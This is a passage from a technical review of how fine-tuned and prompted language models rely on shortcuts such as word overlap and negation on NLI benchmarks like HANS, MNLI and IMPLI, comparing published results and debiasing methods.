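Researchers have since shown that the increase is avoidable. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) tested BERT models for traces of overlap, subsequences and negation words. On MNLI, all the earlier debiasing methods in the comparison made several of these cues easier to extract than ordinary fine-tuning did. The paper's own method, DCT, did not have this effect. It works on the model's internal features instead of only its predictions. On SNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER, DCT made the cues harder to extract.

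It is less clear that a model should lose this information. A model can encode a cue without relying on it, and it may need to notice that two sentences share their words before it examines the word order more closely. It also often needs the word "not" to choose the right label. LEACE, another method in Ravuru and Srivastava's comparison, deletes the directions in BERT's vectors that correspond to the verified cues. It lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy by about 15 points and its accuracy on HANS's entailing pairs to 72%. Evidently, those directions also carry much of the information the model needs for real inference.

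## Whether prompted large language models fail in the same way

Nearly every model that did badly on HANS or on IMPLI's idiom pairs had first been trained on MNLI. If these models learned from MNLI to treat similar sentences as entailing, a language model given only instructions might do better. If the weakness comes from how language models handle text in general, such a model should do about as badly.

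### What a prompted model may have learned already

Prompting a model means giving it a written instruction with the premise and hypothesis, then reading the label from its answer. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the model may never learn which wordings go with which label in a particular dataset. That may be why prompted models did badly on SEA-NLI when Chomphooyod and colleagues withheld the premises, although the models may also have answered "neutral" to most pairs, which is the sensible label without a premise.

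A prompted model can still pick up cues in other ways. Its pretraining text may include the benchmark, its developers may have used NLI pairs when they trained it to follow instructions, and the prompt may contain examples. A model may also share some of the crowd workers' habits, as GPT-4 did when it wrote hypotheses for Proebsting and Poliak.

Madaan and colleagues looked for benchmark text in the pretraining data of two Llama-style models that they trained from scratch. For each test pair, they computed the share of its tokens that belong to an eight-token sequence also found in the pretraining data. They then compared accuracy on the full test set with accuracy on the pairs whose share fell below various thresholds. They found almost no HANS text. Large parts of MNLI and SNLI matched, probably because the premises come from public sources, but this did not raise the scores. Memorised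 test pairs therefore probably do not explain these two models' results. Outsiders cannot run this check on commercial models whose training data is undisclosed.

### One model before and after fine-tuning

To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested BERT and RoBERTa with and without it in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*. They put a blank between the premise and the hypothesis and compared the probabilities of "yes", "maybe" and "no" as the missing word, which gives an NLI label without a new output layer. They then fine-tuned each model in the same fill-in-the-blank format on 512 examples per label, or 1,536 pairs. For the larger RoBERTa, the table gives the median over five random samples of training pairs.

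| Model | MNLI before | MNLI after | HANS before | HANS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger RoBERTa | 51.1% | 84.3% | 62.6% | 54.8% |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 48.2% | 74.4% | 58.1% | 49.9% |
| Larger BERT | 45.3% | 70.9% | 55.4% | 50.0% |
| Smaller BERT | 43.5% | 63.2% | 55.9% | 50.1% |

All four models got much better at MNLI and worse at HANS. On the lexical overlap pairs, the larger RoBERTa's accuracy reached 100% for entailment and fell below 10% for non-entailment. Three other wordings of the prompt gave similar results. HANS accuracy fell less when training used 32 examples per label for as many updates as one pass through the larger set, so the number of different examples seems to matter more than the number of updates.

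Utama and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning can destroy useful knowledge from pretraining. The drop on HANS doesn't quite establish this, because accuracy on a balanced test also falls when a model just favours one answer more strongly. A model that favours neither answer and gets 62.6% right has a *d′*, a measure of how well it tells the two labels apart, of about 0.6. A model that gets 99% of the entailing pairs and 10.6% of the non-entailing pairs right averages 54.8%, but its *d′* is about 1.1. These splits are only illustrations, but they show that accuracy can fall while the ability to tell the labels apart improves. The models weren't good at HANS before fine-tuning either, since guessing gets 50%.

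To protect what the model had learned in pretraining, the researchers added a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values:

loss = α × (ordinary loss) + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its pretrained value, and α rises during training so that the penalty fades. With this penalty, the larger RoBERTa scored 60.2% on HANS and 82.7% on MNLI. Freezing the lowest 18 of its 24 layers did slightly better on HANS (61.6%) but lost much more on MNLI (76.5%). Most of the bias towards predicting "entailment" thus seems to be avoidable with little loss on MNLI, at least with so few training pairs.

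### GPT-4 and its contemporaries on HANS

Larger models that follow written instructions gave very uneven results. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces Shortcut Suite, a collection of tests that includes 3,000 HANS pairs for each of the three heuristics. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 100% on the non-entailing lexical overlap pairs, which BERT fine-tuned on MNLI usually gets wrong. GPT-4 did less well on subsequence pairs, scoring 95.8% on the entailing ones and 73.5% on the non-entailing ones. Llama 2 13B scored 99.7% and 6.0% on these, results as lopsided as those of fine-tuned BERT.

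The researchers also asked the models to reason step by step before giving a label. The table shows accuracy on the subsequence pairs with and without this reasoning. The averages over the two labels are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Direct: entailing | Direct: non-entailing | Direct: average | Reasoning: entailing | Reasoning: non-entailing | Reasoning: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
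| GPT-4 | 95.8% | 73.5% | 85% | 98.0% | 61.3% | 80% |
| Gemini Pro | 88.6% | 48.6% | 69% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.6% | 58.3% | 58% | 65.3% | 59.3% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 66% | 83.7% | 63.5% | 74% |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.7% | 6.0% | 53% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 55% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99.7% | 39.9% | 70% | 93.9% | 58.2% | 76% |

Yuan and colleagues concluded that reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. With reasoning, Llama 2 13B did stop answering "entailment" to nearly everything, but its *d′* fell from about 1.2 to 0.2, which is close to guessing. GPT-4 got worse on the non-entailing subsequence pairs.

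Reasoning helped more on the constituent pairs, such as "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" and "The student waited". GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80% to 94% on the non-entailing pairs and fell by less than a point on the entailing ones. With both labels weighted equally, reasoning improved average accuracy for eight of the ten models on constituent pairs, but for only four on subsequence pairs and three on lexical overlap pairs. Explicit reasoning may help most with words like "unless" and "if", although this is a guess.

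Some of the written reasoning contains the same mistake as the label. From "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers", one model inferred that the managers introduced the bankers. Its explanation moved "that" after "believed", as if the doctors believed that the managers introduced the bankers. This looks more like a misreading of a difficult sentence than a label chosen by matching words, although matching words could have caused the misreading.

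The suite also tests negation by adding a supposedly irrelevant clause, such as "and green is not red", to MNLI hypotheses. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, about as large a drop as fine-tuned RoBERTa's in a similar test, and it answered "contradiction" more often. Some of the drop may come from the test itself, because two of the six clauses, "and nothing comes from nothing" and "and history never change", are not plainly true, and a careful reader could reasonably change the label. With reasoning and three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 67.3%.

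Yuan's group reported that larger models are more prone to shortcuts when they answer without reasoning, but the evidence for this is mixed. On the non-entailing subsequence pairs, Llama 2 scored 46% at 7B, 6% at 13B and 54% at 70B, so accuracy didn't consistently rise or fall with size. The Llama 3 results fit the claim better, since the 70B model got 11% of the non-entailing constituent pairs right and the 8B model got 40%.

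### MNLI examples in the prompt

Three MNLI examples in the prompt had an effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo that resembles fine-tuning, although its weights did not change. Its MNLI accuracy rose from 57% to 62%. On HANS, it became much more willing to answer "entailment":

| Examples in the prompt | Lexical overlap: non-entailing | Subsequence: non-entailing | Constituent: non-entailing | Entailing pairs |
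|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 58.3% | 40.2% | 59–70% |
| Three from MNLI | 38.7% | 23.3% | 9.3% | 91–97% |
| Three from the test's own dataset | 90.3% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 82–86% |

Yuan's group suggested that the model picks up biases from the examples, but three pairs can hardly show the model how often overlapping sentences are entailing in MNLI. GPT-3.5 had answered "neutral" too often on ordinary MNLI pairs, and the examples may have just made it less cautious. On the subsequence and constituent pairs, the average score over the two labels changed by only about a point, as expected from a shift in caution. On the lexical overlap pairs, the average fell by eleven points, so the examples did some harm there. GPT-4 was much more stable, and its score on the non-entailing constituent pairs rose from 80% to 92%.

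Fine-tuning on MNLI produces a lean toward answering "entailment" more reliably than prompting does, even in newer and larger models. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on part of MNLI, it got 99.9% of the entailing HANS pairs right and 39.2% of the non-entailing ones. They did not test the model without fine-tuning, but Shortcut Suite tested the closely related Llama 3 8B. Prompted without examples, that model got about 84% of the entailing pairs and 59% of the non-entailing ones right, averaged over the three heuristics.

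The overall scores are similar, at about 70% and 72%, but the fine-tuned model leans much more towards "entailment", with a *c* of about −1.7 against −0.4 for the prompted one. It also has the higher *d′* (roughly 2.8 against 1.2, though *d′* is unstable when a rate is so close to 100%). The comparison is rough because the two tests used different versions of Llama and different selections of pairs. Still, it matches the RoBERTa result in suggesting that MNLI training mostly adds a lean towards "entailment" and need not make the model worse at telling the pairs apart.

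Including the right principle in the fine-tuning data did little to prevent this. When Gao's group wrote it before every training pair, accuracy on the non-entailing pairs rose from 39% to 42% for Llama but fell from 45% to 43% for Qwen 2.5 7B. A training loss that also penalised giving the right answer under a misleading principle worked somewhat better, raising accuracy to 48% for Llama and 50% for Qwen.

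### GPT-4o and meaning graphs

GPT-4o did better than most of the earlier prompted models. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, found that it scored 82% on HANS with no examples in the prompt. BERT fine-tuned on MNLI scored 52% and answered "entailment" to 95% of the pairs. GPT-4o's score is above the crowd workers' 76% and well below the linguists' 97%. The two models' MNLI scores, 91% for GPT-4o and 84% for BERT, aren't comparable because the prompt allowed only "Yes" or "No", so GPT-4o did not have to separate neutral from contradiction.

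The researchers then added to the prompt a graph of each sentence's meaning, showing who did what to whom. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on HANS to 87% but lowered its accuracy on MNLI to 75%. On HANS, the model gave 1,759 more "No" answers and about 1,500 more correct answers overall, so nearly all the additional "No" answers must have been right. On MNLI, it gave 2,274 more "No" answers and about 1,600 fewer correct answers overall, so most of the additional "No" answers were wrong. The graphs seem to exaggerate small differences between sentences, which helps on HANS but hurts when a correct hypothesis uses different words from the premise.

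Without the graphs, GPT-4o must have accepted at least a tenth of the non-entailing HANS pairs, or so many additional "No" answers could not have been right. Its errors therefore include the kind that fine-tuned models make, but the accuracy figures don't show whether most of its errors are of that kind.

### Metaphors in IMPLI

The best evidence on figurative language comes from Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, who prompted seven models with IMPLI's gold metaphor pairs and four other datasets. Qwen2.5 72B got 95.0% of the 668 IMPLI pairs right, compared with about 86% for fine-tuned RoBERTa. Even if all 33 of Qwen's errors were on non-entailing pairs, it would still have got about 88% of those pairs right, compared with 84% for RoBERTa.

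The prompt that produced this score explained the task and gave two examples. The researchers call it a chain-of-thought prompt, but they asked for "yes" or "no" and cut the answer off after five tokens, so the model wrote out no reasoning. Small models' scores depended heavily on the prompt. Llama 3 8B scored about 40% on IMPLI without examples and 83% with the longer prompt. Answers that contained neither "yes" nor "no" counted as errors, so a low score without examples may partly reflect a failure to follow the answer format.

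When the language model Command R+ rewrote the metaphorical sentences literally, Qwen's accuracy fell on all five datasets, not just on IMPLI. The table also gives the average edit distance between premise and hypothesis:

| Dataset | Distance, original | Accuracy, original | Distance, rewritten | Accuracy, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 6 | 95.4% | 24 | 88.6% |
| IMPLI | 12 | 95.0% | 35 | 87.6% |
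| FLUTE | 24 | 87.5% | 37 | 86.7% |
| Fig-QA | 27 | 85.2% | 36 | 80.6% |
| Meta4XNLI | 101 | 90.5% | 108 | 88.6% |

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri concluded that word overlap and sentence length influence the scores more than metaphor does. The two datasets with the most overlap have the highest scores and lost the most accuracy when rewriting reduced the overlap. But Meta4XNLI, which consists of naturally written sentences, has by far the largest distances and still ranks third. Part of its distance is due to length, because its sentences are about twice as long as those in the other datasets.

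The bigger difficulty is that rewriting changed more than the overlap. In one Meta4XNLI premise, a woman had been a fashion house's muse for seven years. In the rewritten version, she had worked for it as a model, which doesn't entail that she was its muse. Qwen correctly answered "non-entailment", but the scoring still used the old label and counted this as an error. Other rewrites kept a metaphor or added one. The researchers list these problems as types of error but don't report how common each is, so it is unclear how much of the 7.5-point drop on IMPLI comes from lower overlap. Heavier rewriting also creates more chances to change the meaning, which could explain why the largest drops occur with the largest increases in distance.

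Their error counts hint that metaphor matters too. Qwen made 83 errors on the rewritten IMPLI pairs, 77 of them on pairs it had got right before. Only six pairs were wrong both times, so rewriting corrected 27 of the original 33 errors. Some of these corrections may be luck, but a literal premise is also easier to understand.

Results on Fig-QA suggest the same. People wrote its sentences in pairs that differ only in the figurative comparison. "The girl had the flightiness of a sparrow" entails that she was very fickle, and the version with "a rock" entails that she was very stable. Both premises appear with both hypotheses, so shared words help little in choosing the label. All four smaller models improved by 1.5 to 7 points after the rewriting, although the overlap had decreased. The three larger models did worse, perhaps because they could already interpret most of the comparisons and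 the rewriting mainly introduced inaccuracies.

Qwen rejects most non-entailing hypotheses that repeat most of the premise, whereas a model relying on overlap the way BERT does on HANS would accept them. The overlap more likely helps Qwen by making the one difference between the sentences easy to spot, so a score of 95% on IMPLI may not measure understanding of metaphor. The researchers' complaint that such datasets are unrealistic is therefore more convincing than their explanation of the scores.

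They did not test Qwen on IMPLI's idiom pairs. Fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 35% on the hand-written non-entailing idiom pairs, which are much harder than the metaphors, so Qwen's 95% on the metaphors gives little indication of how it would do on those pairs.

### Whether NLI benchmarks still separate models

Developers stopped reporting NLI scores when large language models arrived, possibly because the benchmarks had become too easy to be informative. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues checked whether they were too easy, using three sizes of Llama 3.1 and three Mistral models. All six were base models, pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. The researchers presented each pair as a multiple-choice question and took the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer.

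Without examples, the models did poorly on nearly everything. One example improved the scores considerably, and the gains levelled off at around ten. Examples harmed GPT-3.5's performance on HANS, but those examples came from MNLI, whereas Madaan's group took theirs from the benchmark they were testing. Base models also have more to learn from examples, including what kind of answer to give.

Larger models beat smaller ones on SNLI, MNLI, HANS and ANLI, so these benchmarks could still distinguish between the models of that time. ANLI, whose examples were written to fool existing models, was the hardest, and no model scored above 70% on its third and most difficult part. The exception was αNLI, in which a model picks the more likely of two explanations for a pair of events. Llama 3.1 405B did no better on it than the 70B model, which scored about 85%.

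When two Llama-style models were tested on HANS during pretraining, the 70B model improved over two trillion tokens, while the 8B model never rose above chance. Some ability to handle these pairs can therefore develop without MNLI fine-tuning, but it takes a large model or a lot of text.

Some of the apparent room for improvement on MNLI comes from labels that people disagree on. Madaan's group used pairs for which earlier researchers had collected 100 human labels each. Taking the majority label as correct changed the answer for 32% of the MNLI pairs in the collection, and Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy on them rose from 64% to 70%. The model was often nearly perfect where people agreed and much less accurate where they didn't. A higher MNLI score may therefore come from guessing which side of a disagreement the official label is on. The researchers suggest instead comparing the model's probabilities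 with the distribution of human labels. By that measure, larger models were closer to people than smaller models were, but they still differed from people more than two groups of people differed from each other.

### Missing results for the newest models

The strongest models of late 2026 appear to have no published scores on HANS, NLI contrast sets or IMPLI's idiom pairs. The failures of GPT-4 and Llama 2 are not evidence about these newer models, since prompted models from 2023 to 2025 already differed greatly from one another.

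The closest recent results come from other tasks. In a multilingual multiple-choice test, GPT-5.2 still chose the wrong meaning for nearly half of the idioms that were used literally, though some of the answer options were flawed. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on sentences with nested clauses. Without extended reasoning, the models did better on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, with median gaps of 27, 23 and 15 points. This suggests that they sometimes relied on what usually happens instead of working out the grammar. This shortcut differs from word overlap, and the vocabulary of HANS rules it out.

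Testing a current model on IMPLI's 1,161 gold idiom pairs would take little compute. The results should report accuracy separately for the entailing, antonym and hand-written non-entailing pairs, with and without reasoning. Because the dataset has been public since 2022, newer models may have been trained on it, so a convincing test would also need newly written pairs.
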